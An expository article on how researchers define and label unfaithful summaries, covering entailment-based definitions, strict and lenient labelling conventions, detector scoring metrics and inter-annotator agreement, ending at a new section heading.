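# What counts as an unfaithful summary, and how the answer changes measured gaps between writing and judging

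## What a faithfulness label says

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to produce a shorter version of a text while keeping the main information. The original text, such as a news report, the minutes of a meeting or a scientific article, is called the source. Today the program is usually a large language model, which writes its own sentences instead of copying them from the source, and these sentences can make claims that the source doesn't support. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives an example. An article reported the death of the world's oldest person and gave her date of birth as March 5, 1898, but a summarization model wrote that she had died on that date.

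Researchers call a summary or sentence faithful if the source supports every statement in it, and unfaithful otherwise. To measure how often models write unfaithful summaries, they collect sources and summaries into a benchmark. Annotators then read each summary against its source and label the summary, or each of its sentences, faithful or unfaithful. The model that wrote the summaries scores well if annotators label most of its summaries faithful. The same labels are used to test detectors, which are models or programs that try to match the annotators' labels without a human reader.

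In a pilot by Durmus and Diab's team, annotators could not agree whether a line about Chelsea beating Chelsea 5-3 was faithful. The team therefore asked first whether a sentence was meaningful, and only then whether it was faithful. Annotators who answered "unfaithful" also marked whether the information was absent from the source or contradicted it.

Nobody can check all the text that models produce, so developers would like models to do the checking. People compare writing with judging because this works only if models judge reliably, above all where they write badly. Testing that takes labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, note that detectors already serve as reward models, which score another model's outputs during training so that it learns to produce more of what scores well. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, tested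 OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles. About 6% of the sentences it wrote were unfaithful, and as a detector it missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences in the test. These rates alone don't show that GPT-5 writes better than it judges, because the 6% is a share of all its sentences, whereas the detection test left out sentences on which careful readers might differ. Researchers still use the same model in both roles with newer systems. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write summaries and then rate one another's.

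### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is a relation between a summary and its source. It differs from factuality, because a statement is factual if it is true, whether or not the source contains it. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a passage which states that water has a smell. The summary "water is odorless" would be factual but unfaithful to that passage, while a summary that repeated the passage's claim would be faithful but false.

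The literature does not separate the terms as neatly. Bao and colleagues point out that "hallucination" covers both failures. The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) even uses "faithfulness" to mean truth about the world when the task is open-ended, such as writing a news article from scratch. For summarization, where the input already holds all the information the output needs, it uses the word to mean consistency with the source.

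### Entailment, and a bridge at Lyon

The standard formal reading of "support" is entailment. A text entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the text is. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, count a summary as faithful only if the source entails it. The reverse can hardly hold, because a summary leaves things out.

Computational linguists call the task of deciding such questions natural language inference. If D is the source and s is a sentence of the summary, D may entail s (written D ⊨ s), contradict s by entailing its negation, or do neither, in which case s is neutral. Ding and colleagues divide the neutral sentences using E, knowledge about the world from outside the document. A neutral sentence is "Out-Dependent" if D and E together entail it, and "Fabricated" if they do not. E excludes knowledge of the language itself,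 since nobody can read a document without that knowledge. A sentence is "Ambiguous" if it has several plausible readings that would earn different labels.

A constructed example shows where these definitions settle matters and where they leave room. The source reads: "The mayor of Lyon opened the new bridge on Friday. Two ministers who had been invited stayed away." Four summaries of it are:

- The bridge opened on Sunday.
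- The mayor of the French city opened the bridge.
- Two ministers boycotted the opening.
- Ministers shun new bridge.

The Sunday summary contradicts the source, and an annotator who passes it has made a slip.

Nothing in the source indicates that Lyon is in France, so the source alone doesn't entail the sentence about the French city. The source and that fact together do entail it, so the sentence is Out-Dependent. Without misreading anything, some annotators will pass the sentence because they find the fact too obvious to need support, while others will fail it because the instruction is to use only the source.

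The boycott summary is harder to label. In the source, ministers were invited to an opening and stayed away, and the word "boycotted" adds a motive. They may have been protesting, but they may also have been ill, and an encyclopaedia can't settle which. Readers therefore disagree about whether "boycotted" is an ordinary inference or an invention.

The headline "Ministers shun new bridge" leaves out the mayor and makes the ministers' absence the main news. The verb is part of the problem, because it again hints at a motive. If "miss" replaced "shun", the source would support the headline well enough, but readers would still get a different idea of what happened on Friday. An entailment test checks one statement at a time, so it can't show whether a summary keeps how much emphasis the source gave each fact.

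Only the Sunday summary is beyond dispute. The other three are disputed cases, meaning that competent annotators can label them either way without making a mistake. How often real annotators disagree on such cases has to be measured.

Entailment can also be used to build detectors. In an early version that Li and colleagues describe, a program scores how strongly each source sentence entails each summary sentence, keeps the best score for each summary sentence, and averages these scores. This method can miss support that is spread across source sentences. In the Lyon example, "Two ministers stayed away from the bridge opening" draws on both sentences of the source, and neither entails it alone. Entailment still did better than the alternatives of its time. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found that entailment scores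 correlated with human faithfulness labels at 0.431, against 0.197 for the best of the measures that count words shared with a reference summary.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

The field's older vocabulary comes from the same 2020 study. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles, each with a journalist's introductory sentence and one-sentence summaries from four neural models. Three annotators marked every span in these sentences that was "not supported by the input document", but not paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article. The study called a marked span an intrinsic hallucination if it misused material from the article and an extrinsic one if it brought in material from elsewhere.

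"Intrinsic" at first described errors made from the article's own words, whether or not the article contradicted them. One model called Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", and the error was annotated as intrinsic because the words came from the article, which neither confirmed nor contradicted the description. By 2022 Li and colleagues were defining the terms in the language of inference, and this newer sense has become common. An intrinsic error now contradicts the source, while extrinsic content is neither stated nor contradicted by the source and may be true or false. Bao and colleagues use "extrinsic" more narrowly, only for additions that are also not factual, and call acceptable true additions "benign". The French-city summary is therefore extrinsic for Li and colleagues, benign for Bao and colleagues and Out-Dependent for Ding and colleagues, although all three groups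 agree on the facts.

The 2020 counts show why it was worth distinguishing intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations. Intrinsic ones appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' sentences and in 17% to 20% of the models' summaries, so their rate separated careful writing from careless writing. But extrinsic ones were more common in the journalists' sentences, at 73.1%, than in any model's summaries. The journalists were presumably adding true background, whereas over 90% of the models' extrinsic additions were wrong. An annotator who knows only that a phrase is extrinsic cannot tell whether it is true. Maynez and colleagues thought summaries should be free to add true background, and reported that the field had no consensus on this.

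### Three labelling conventions

A benchmark with one correct answer per item needs a rule for disputed cases. This rule, written or unwritten, is its labelling convention. Under a strict convention, anything that the source alone does not support counts as unfaithful. Under a lenient convention, disputed cases count as faithful, and only contradictions and unsupported inventions, such as a made-up price for the Lyon bridge, count as unfaithful. An excluding convention removes disputed cases before scoring.

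Suppose a model wrote the four Lyon summaries and a fifth that nobody could object to, "Lyon's mayor opened a new bridge on Friday". The pass rate for these five summaries depends on the convention. The strict convention passes one in five, and the lenient convention passes four in five. The excluding convention keeps only the Sunday summary and the fifth, and passes one of those two.

Several recent benchmarks exclude borderline items. Koupaee and colleagues argue for this on grounds of fairness, since an evaluator should not lose marks for choosing one of two legitimate readings. Seo and colleagues reviewed 1,749 items from 14 existing benchmarks, removed 159 as ambiguous, and corrected 117 labels that they judged to be plain mistakes. Ding and colleagues leave their Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences, about a tenth of the total, out of their main accuracy figures. The fairness argument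 is a good one, but a detector in use will meet borderline cases, and a score computed without them does not measure how it handles them.

The choice of detector can also determine the convention. A detector built on natural language inference usually treats both "neutral" and "contradiction" as unfaithful. This is the strict convention, and the detector applies it even when the annotators who supplied the correct answers were lenient.

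### Scoring a detector

Once summaries are labelled, a detector can be scored by counting how often its verdicts match the labels. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) give the counts for FaithJudge, a detector in which a language model judges a summary after seeing other summaries of the same article with the annotators' markings. They too excluded the disputed summaries, which left 599.

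| | Detector: unfaithful | Detector: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: unfaithful | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Annotators: faithful | 27 | 176 | 203 |

Recall is the share of unfaithful summaries that the detector catches, here 322 of 396, or 81.3%. Specificity is the share of faithful summaries that it passes, 176 of 203, or 86.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 84.0%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so a detector can't score well by giving every summary the same label. A detector that called all 599 summaries unfaithful would be right about 396 of them, an ordinary accuracy of 66%. But its recall would be 100% and its specificity zero, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The best entailment-based detector in *SummaC* (2021) averaged 74.4% balanced accuracy over six datasets. The best detector that Bao and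 colleagues tried reached only 58%, on summaries they had picked because popular detectors disagreed about them.

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. For the unfaithful class, precision is the share of the detector's "unfaithful" verdicts that are right, 322 of 349, or 92.3%, and F1 is 86.4%. F1 for the faithful class is 77.7%, so macro F1 is 82.1%. Some papers use the name for another formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. That formula gives 82.6% on these counts, but the two results can differ much more. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) recommends averaging the class scores because the other formula can overrate a detector that heavily favours one label.

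The choice between balanced accuracy and macro F1 matters when benchmarks contain different shares of unfaithful summaries. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that macro F1 depends on that share, but the average of the class recalls, which for two classes is balanced accuracy, does not. Multiplying the faithful row of the table by ten lowers the share of unfaithful summaries from 66% to 16%. Balanced accuracy stays at 84.0%, but macro F1 falls to 78.1%, even though the detector's recall on each class is unchanged.

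Opitz's result holds when the added items resemble the ones already in their row. Changing the labelling convention doesn't meet this condition, because it moves particular summaries to the other row or out of the table, and those summaries are unlike the rest. If a strict convention counts the French-city summary as unfaithful, a detector that has learned that Lyon is in France may well label it faithful, which would lower the detector's recall.

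## How far annotators agree

Scoring a detector against annotators' labels treats those labels as correct. But two annotators often label the same summary differently, and no detector can match both. How serious this problem is depends on how often and why annotators disagree.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Some of it is luck, because even people who labelled summaries without reading them would sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

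κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. The agreement predicted by chance, p_e, is how often two annotators would agree if each labeled items at random but marked the same share unfaithful as they actually did.

Suppose two annotators label 100 summaries and agree on 90. If each marks half of the summaries unfaithful, then by chance both would choose "unfaithful" for 25% and "faithful" for another 25%. So p_e is 0.50, and kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. If each marks only one in ten unfaithful, p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

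| | Both say unfaithful | They disagree | Both say faithful | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each marks 50 of 100 | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Each marks 10 of 100 | 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 |

When one annotator marks 50 summaries as unfaithful, the other agrees on 45 of them, but when one marks ten, the other agrees on only five. This is why the second kappa is lower. It doesn't mean the annotators were less careful, since annotators who each misjudge one summary in twenty will agree on about 90% of summaries in either dataset. Comparing kappas directly is therefore misleading when the datasets contain different shares of unfaithful summaries.

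Fleiss's kappa uses the same formula for three or more annotators. Observed agreement becomes the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over sentences. If one of three annotators dissents on a sentence, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that sentence is one third. Chance agreement is calculated from the proportion of each label, pooled over all annotators.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the labels among the items. For the two examples above it gives 0.80 and 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Researchers use it because it handles missing labels and rating scales. On a five-point scale they often square the distance between two ratings, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha can still be low when ratings are close together. If two annotators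 give every summary a 4 or a 5 at random, they are never more than a point apart, but shuffling would produce just as much disagreement, so alpha is about zero.

### Agreement on news summaries

Most measurements come from two collections of news articles. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles with bullet-point summaries that stay close to the text, whereas XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries that reword the text much more and add much more to it.

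Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected labels for 2,250 model-written summaries from the CNN/DailyMail and XSum datasets. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each of 4,942 sentences. The workers first had to pass a test, and the researchers kept checking their work with planted errors. Fleiss's kappa was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual, meaning supported by the article, and on average 91% of annotators agreed with the majority. With three annotators and two labels, the 91% figure implies that they were unanimous on about 73% of sentences and split two to one on the rest.

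Workers who rejected a sentence also chose the type of error, such as a wrong person, a wrong date or information from outside the article. Pagnoni and colleagues calculated kappa for the type only on sentences that all three workers had rejected, and it was still just 0.39. Some of these disagreements are harmless if the only question is whether the sentence is wrong. They matter more under a lenient convention, which has to separate contradictions and inventions from acceptable additions.

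After the Chelsea pilot, Durmus and colleagues tried to remove one source of disagreement by asking whether a sentence was faithful only if at least four of five annotators had found it meaningful. On the remaining sentences, 76% to 95% of annotators sided with the majority for models trained on CNN/DailyMail, and 70% to 72% did for models trained on XSum.

These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. The 95% is for the model BertSum, whose sentences annotators labeled faithful 95% of the time. Annotators who assigned "faithful" at random at that rate would also agree with the majority about 95% of the time. On XSum, random labels in the observed proportions would match the majority about 70% of the time, if five people judged each sentence for faithfulness, as five did for grammar. So after the meaningless sentences were removed, annotators agreed on XSum hardly more than they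 would by chance.

Pagnoni and colleagues compare their 91% with an average of 76.7% for the earlier study. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because a majority of their three annotators is always at least 67%, while a majority of the earlier study's five can be as low as 60%. Still, their kappa of 0.58 is well above chance, so their protocol did get more consistent answers.

Ratings give annotators more ways to differ. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts and crowd workers rate 16 models' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles for coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency, the quality closest to faithfulness. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports an average agreement of 0.49 among the crowd workers. The experts reached an alpha of 0.71, but only in a second round. *HaRiM+* (2022) attributes the improvement to new instructions between the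 rounds.

The two groups also differed from each other. One article was about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover in front of tourists. A summary of it claimed that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". Experts rated this summary 2.0 out of 5 for consistency and an accurate one 5.0, while crowd workers rated them 3.4 and 3.8. A third summary was accurate but garbled, with "camera camera camera" in the middle. Experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. Crowd workers gave it 3.2 for consistency, lower than their score for the summary with the false claim, so they may have been rating general quality under every heading. Fabbri and colleagues picked these few examples as illustrations, but *HaRiM+* plots the two groups' average ratings against each other and finds that they look unrelated.

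Researchers have tried narrower tasks to raise agreement. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, annotators decided whether small units of content, each roughly one fact, appeared in a summary, and alpha was about 0.75. That task concerns what a summary includes rather than whether it is faithful, but the result suggests that people answer small questions more consistently.

In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) compared rating with ranking. Some crowd workers rated the consistency of each summary from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. Others saw four summaries of an article and picked the most and the least consistent, and in one version they also scored how far apart those two were. Three workers judged each summary. Besides alpha, the researchers reported split-half reliability, which they calculated by dividing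 the annotations into two groups and correlating the groups' scores for the four models.

| Protocol | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best and worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best and worst, with distance | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

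Workers gave most CNN/DailyMail summaries a 4 or a 5, so the alpha of 0.04 there resembles the example of two annotators choosing between those scores. Ranking helped on that dataset by making workers choose between summaries they would have rated the same. On XSum, where quality varied more, ratings did about as well as ranking. Alpha stayed below 0.32 throughout, even where the split-half figures were above 0.9. Workers can therefore disagree about most individual summaries and still put the models in much the same order, because their differences average out.

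Ranking summaries is enough to compare the models that write them, but detectors need a correct label for each summary. Ranking can't supply one, because the best of four summaries may still be unfaithful.

### Three protocols on the same stories

Different studies use different texts, so a difference in agreement may come from the texts rather than the protocol. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by applying several protocols to the same 96 language-model summaries of 32 amateur short stories from Reddit.

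The choice of annotators alone made a large difference to how many summaries were judged faithful. Four people from each group labelled every summary, and a summary passed if at least three of them called it faithful. Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, workers from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, passed 64%, and the researchers themselves passed 45%.

They then compared three fuller protocols. In the sentence protocol, three Upwork workers labelled each sentence and gave a reason whenever they rejected one. In the expert protocol, three of the researchers labelled whole summaries and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. In the hybrid protocol, GPT-4 listed possible errors, and three new Upwork workers considered the list before labelling the summary.

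| Protocol | Fleiss's kappa | Summaries called faithful | Unfaithful summaries that only this protocol found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.85 | 64% | 2 |
| Expert | 0.27 (before discussion) | 55% | 4 |
| Hybrid | 0.23 | 32% | 6 |

The experts found 19 unfaithful summaries that the sentence protocol had missed, and missed 11 that it had caught. This happened despite a kappa of 0.85, which would normally persuade readers that a benchmark's labels were sound. Subbiah and colleagues reviewed the hybrid protocol's errors by hand, then merged the three sets of labels. They ended with 60 unfaithful summaries, 35 of which the sentence protocol had caught.

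The two lower kappas are partly due to labelling whole summaries. The summaries averaged more than five sentences, and overlooking one detail in any sentence can change the label.

Most of the errors each protocol missed were small. In one story the narrator, Jane, throws some tracking tags out of a car window, but in the summary she forces a woman called Margot to do it. Only the sentence protocol caught this. In another story a murderer sets a single plate for himself, and only the experts noticed that in the summary he prepares the meal for his victim. Only the hybrid protocol caught a summary in which a man rejects and insults a woman, when in the story his husband insults her.

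The hybrid protocol also produced false alarms. The researchers accepted 50 of the 65 summaries it rejected. In one case, GPT-4 suggested that a character named Hope was not really a victim of a curse, because the curse was aimed at her father. The workers found this convincing, although Hope says in the story that she was cursed.

Some of the merged labels are disputable. One story is about a terrier who "knew" that his name was Tomorrow, because a girl had once told him "I'll see you tomorrow". The summary calls him "a small terrier named Tomorrow". Only the experts counted this as an error, reasoning that a reader can tell the dog has misunderstood. Another annotator could defend the summary without having overlooked anything. So the rise from 35 to 60 unfaithful summaries reflects some stricter readings as well as missed errors.

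The choice of labels also affected how accurate detectors appeared. Against the sentence protocol's labels, the best automatic method had a balanced accuracy of 67%, and the experts had 69%. Against the merged labels, the method scored 65% and the experts 86%. The experts' 86% is too high, because every error they found went into the merged labels. Even so, someone with only the sentence protocol's labels could have concluded that the method was nearly as good as an expert.

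### Slips, instructions and disputed cases

Annotators disagree for at least three reasons. One may make a mistake, such as overlooking a sentence or misremembering the source. They may interpret the instructions differently, for instance on whether true background information is allowed. Or the case may have no single right label, because the instructions leave it open and careful readers who understand them the same way still differ.

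An agreement figure can't show whether annotators disagree because they make mistakes or because their opinions differ. In FRANK, the annotators split on 27% of sentences. That would happen if each annotator independently made a mistake on one sentence in ten, or if nobody made mistakes but opinion was evenly divided on 36% of sentences. Both cases give 82% raw agreement and the same kappa.

Comparing the majority label with an expert's can separate these two possibilities. If annotators disagree only because they slip, two of the three will rarely slip on the same sentence, so the majority would be wrong on about 3% of sentences and its kappa with a careful expert would be about 0.93. If opinion is evenly divided on 36% of sentences, the majority would match the expert on only half of those, and kappa would stay near 0.58. Pagnoni and colleagues measured 0.86 on 201 items, which is much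 closer to the figure for slips. But they had only one expert, and their instructions settled many potential disputes in advance by counting anything a reader could not deduce from the article as an error.

Earlier work by Falke and colleagues, which Pagnoni and colleagues cite, had a different result. The kappa between crowd workers and experts was 0.65 with three workers and no higher than 0.74 with more than nine. Independent mistakes should almost disappear with that many votes, so the crowd must have differed from the experts systematically, either because workers read the task differently or because most of them missed the same errors.

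Another test is to ask the same person again. Tang and colleagues had 43 workers repeat 860 annotations a week later, without warning them, and the average rating moved by 0.92 of a point on the five-point scale. The texts and instructions had not changed, so much of this movement was probably due to carelessness. Some may have come from people who were unsure about a borderline summary.

If the same annotators agree more after the task is explained to them again, as the experts in *SummEval* did, part of their earlier disagreement came from misunderstanding the task. A second round may also make people more attentive, so the improvement doesn't show how large that part was.

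Discussion helps annotators catch slips, because one can point to a line that another overlooked. The three experts in *STORYSUMM* at first gave the same label to only 46% of summaries, and after discussion they settled every label. Discussion did not resolve everything, though, because they had also removed the stories that were too ambiguous for them to agree on. People can also accept a confident but wrong argument, as the workers did over Hope and the curse. A label settled by discussion is more trustworthy if the annotators record the evidence that changed somebody's mind.

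The best evidence that some disagreements are not mistakes comes from research on natural language inference. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and had 50 people judge each pair. Each person used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was. The researchers removed workers whose answers bore little relation to anyone else's, which left 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgements each.

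They reasoned that random slips would scatter the judgements around one central value, whereas two defensible readings would produce two clusters. For each pair they fitted one model with a single peak and another that could have several, then tested which better predicted ten held-out judgements. Most pairs had a single peak, but in 20% of pairs a second cluster carried more than a fifth of the weight, and it generally reappeared in the held-out judgements. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

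In a further experiment, people disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their judgements rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with whole sentences and 0.56 with full paragraphs. Fatigue from reading longer texts could explain the extra variance, but it would not explain the two-cluster pattern, which was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this experiment exploratory, but it gives little reason to hope that checking a summary against a full article will end disputes.

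The 20% comes from short sentence pairs that the researchers had balanced across the possible labels, so it is not an estimate for summaries. They also deliberately kept the instructions minimal, telling people to use their "best judgment", so some of the second clusters may come from people who understood "likely" differently. Having many annotators rules out accidental errors as the explanation for two clusters, but testing whether the instructions caused them requires rewriting the instructions and collecting new judgments.

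Annotators can keep disagreeing even when there is a right answer. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes annotators who disagreed because some found it hard to imagine a different scenario, although typically only one label was correct. Seo and colleagues re-checked existing benchmarks and found both plain mistakes and ambiguous items.

### What high agreement can establish

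Annotators can agree more closely than this. *LongNovel* (2026) is a benchmark of summaries of novels, with source texts about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and defines eight types of error. Two researchers checked 204 of its summaries, and their agreement on whether a summary was unfaithful was 0.902. Cohen's kappa by type of error ranged from 0.82 for events in the wrong order to 1.00 for wrong numbers, wrong relationships, false causes and invented events. In *STORYSUMM*, agreement among three experts judging summaries of stories less than a page long was 0.27.

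Precise definitions probably explain part of the agreement, but the design of *LongNovel* also made agreement easier. The annotators saw each unfaithful summary beside a faithful one, so they could look for the difference. The researchers chose this arrangement partly because it filters out ambiguous cases. Many of the errors were inserted deliberately, using language models. In a summary of *Sense and Sensibility*, for example, Edward Ferrars became Robert Ferrars. Half of the test summaries were unfaithful, and a given level of raw agreement produces the highest kappa at that proportion. The result shows that people can agree on clear errors even in very long books, but it gives little indication of how they would label "boycotted" in the Lyon example.

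High agreement also doesn't guarantee that annotators have found the errors. The Mechanical Turk workers who passed 97% of the story summaries must have agreed most of the time, yet they missed almost all the errors. Annotators using the sentence protocol reached a kappa of 0.85 but missed 25 summaries out of 60. People tend to miss the same things because a wrong pronoun or a twist in the last line is easy to overlook.

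Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, measured how often annotators correctly labelled answers to questions about long documents. After two rounds of training, annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. Agreement was therefore useful evidence that a label was right. If the two annotators' errors had been independent, however, agreed labels would have been right at least 92% of the time. The small difference is consistent with annotators tending to make the same mistakes.

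Planted errors provide a check that doesn't depend on agreement between annotators, because whoever inserted the error knows the answer. Pagnoni and colleagues used them to monitor their workers, and the altered summaries in *LongNovel* serve the same purpose. Planted errors work for contradictions, such as naming the wrong Ferrars brother.

Agreement figures can't settle a disputed case. Suppose one team's annotators are trained to reject anything the source doesn't contain, and another team's are trained to accept well-known facts. Both teams label a set of summaries that includes "The mayor of the French city opened the bridge", where the source doesn't say the city is French. If every annotator applies the team's rule correctly, kappa is 1.00 within each team, but the first team calls that sentence unfaithful and the second calls it faithful. Each figure shows that the annotators share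 a rule, but choosing between the two rules requires an argument about what summaries are for.

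## True statements that the source does not contain

Annotators label "The mayor of the French city opened the bridge" differently because they disagree about whether a summary may add a true fact. Summarization models often add such facts. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example from XSum. The article quoted a "Mr Juncker" who had spoken to the European Parliament. BART, then one of the best summarization models, called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" in its summary. The title and first name were correct, but neither was in the article. This addition makes the summary unfaithful under a strict convention but not under a lenient one.

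### The case for the strict convention

People who ask for a summary usually want to know what the document contains, and a true addition can mislead them about that. Suppose a summary of a lease says that the landlord must give two months' notice. If the law requires this but the lease has no such clause, the statement is true, but a tenant who looks for the clause in the lease won't find it.

*TRUE* (2022), which converted 11 existing datasets to a single labelling scheme, adopts the strict convention because annotators have a better-defined task if they compare the summary only with the source. Judging whether a statement is true of the world depends partly on the annotator's "knowledge, values and beliefs".

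But many readers care more about a document's subject than its exact contents. Someone who reads a summary of a news story mostly wants to know what happened, and learning that Lyon is French does them no harm. The strict argument is much stronger for leases, medical records and witness statements, where the exact contents matter. It is also stronger when the user has asked only for what the document says. Ding and colleagues instructed their models to answer "solely by the text in the passage", so even a true addition fails the task.

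The strict convention is also easier to apply. Someone checking a summary of a private meeting may have only the minutes, with no way to confirm what they leave out. This matters less for public facts, because a checker can look them up, as the annotators in Cao's and Ding's studies did. But if Cao's annotators found nothing to prove or disprove a detail, they labelled it non-factual, so a true but obscure detail counted as an error.

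Automatic checkers have trouble separating the source's content from outside knowledge. For *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025), Qi, Cao and colleagues took correct summaries and attached a short description to a name in some of them. In a summary that mentioned a hospital in Belfast, they described Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom" in one version and "a city in America" in another. Models then had to sort 1,336 summaries into those with no addition, a true addition or a false one. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached an F1 score of 0.46, against 0.32 for random guessing. With the best method of looking up evidence, it reached 0.50. Recognizing true additions was the main difficulty, and Qi and colleagues attribute much of it to the models' reliance on their own knowledge. The attached descriptions were cruder than a summarizer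 would normally write, but the result suggests that giving a checker more knowledge doesn't by itself solve the problem.

A model that supplies Juncker's title from memory may supply a wrong title in the next summary, and a reader can't tell which has happened. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries. The articles supported 1,921 of these details, and another 55 misused something in the article. The remaining 862 came from outside the article. About half of them (441) were true, and the other 421 were false or impossible to confirm. Many of the true ones seemed to come from other XSum articles in BART's training data.

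True and false additions can still get different labels. Annotators could separate them consistently, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.809. Cao and colleagues also built a classifier that compared a detail's probability given only the rest of the summary with its probability given the article as well. Both probabilities tended to be low for false additions. Using these probabilities and a check for whether the detail appeared in the article, the classifier correctly labeled 91% of details as factual or not, compared with 81% for the check alone. When it also had to separate true additions from supported details, however, it identified only 56% of the false additions.

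The researchers then used the classifier to train a summarizer, penalizing only the details that the classifier judged false. The share of details judged true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, and true additions became slightly more common. These figures may overstate the improvement, because they come from the same classifier that determined the penalties. Still, the experiment shows that developers can try to discourage false additions without discouraging true ones.

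The weight this argument deserves depends on how often a model's additions are wrong. In the older summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied, over 90% of additions were wrong, so a rule against all additions excluded few true statements. It excludes more when half of the additions are true.

### The case for the lenient convention

Readers need some background knowledge to understand even a plain text. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a short biography of George Harrison, which gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. A summarizer could write that Harrison was 25 when his album came out. To accept this, a reader has to subtract one date from the other. The reader also has to know that George is usually a man's name and that musicians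 release albums, to understand that "his album" means Harrison's. An annotator who used nothing but the source would have to reject many good summaries.

A defender of the strict convention can reply that using knowledge to understand a sentence is different from adding knowledge to it. Readers need to know what a mayor is to understand the Lyon story, but a summary doesn't have to include a definition. Ding and colleagues draw this line when they don't count knowledge of the language as outside knowledge. The reply is sound for most cases, although it is hard to say whether a fact such as George being a man's name is knowledge of the language or outside knowledge.

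Additions can also make a summary more useful. Maynez and colleagues point out that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game, and that a summary for a particular audience should reflect that audience's needs. Adding Juncker's title, for example, helps a reader who has never heard of him.

Journalists add background too, and strict scoring penalizes them for it. For 200 CNN/DailyMail articles, Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge the journalists' own summaries and those of three models. The annotators first set aside summaries that didn't make sense on their own. Of the rest, they judged only 54% of the journalists' summaries to be fully supported by the article, compared with 87% for BigBird, which writes its own sentences, and 99% for MatchSum, which copies sentences from the article. One journalist's summary reported that the football club Blackpool were bottom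 of their division, which the article didn't mention.

A scoring rule that ranks a copying program so far above professional writers measures something narrower than summary quality. But the 54% figure is not a rate of harmless additions, because some of the unsupported statements may have been wrong. Others may have had support outside the article text, since the CNN/DailyMail summaries come from bullet points that appeared with headlines and pictures.

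An addition also isn't faithful just because it is useful. A benchmark can separately score how well a summary serves its reader and whether the source supports it. Users may need to know which statements they could find in the document, and a combined score would hide this.

A deeper argument for leniency is that writers leave out what they expect their readers to know. The Blackpool journalist may have assumed that football fans already knew the league table. If so, those fans would have understood more from the article than its words entail, and a summary that states the missing information for other readers may still be faithful to what the writer meant.

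That argument makes a document's content depend on who reads it, so a rule based on what readers already know has to specify the reader. In a pilot for Bao and colleagues' benchmark, many of the sports summaries required knowledge of European sports terms that the annotators didn't have. Those annotators would have called unsupported some statements that a fan would find obvious.

### The generic hearer

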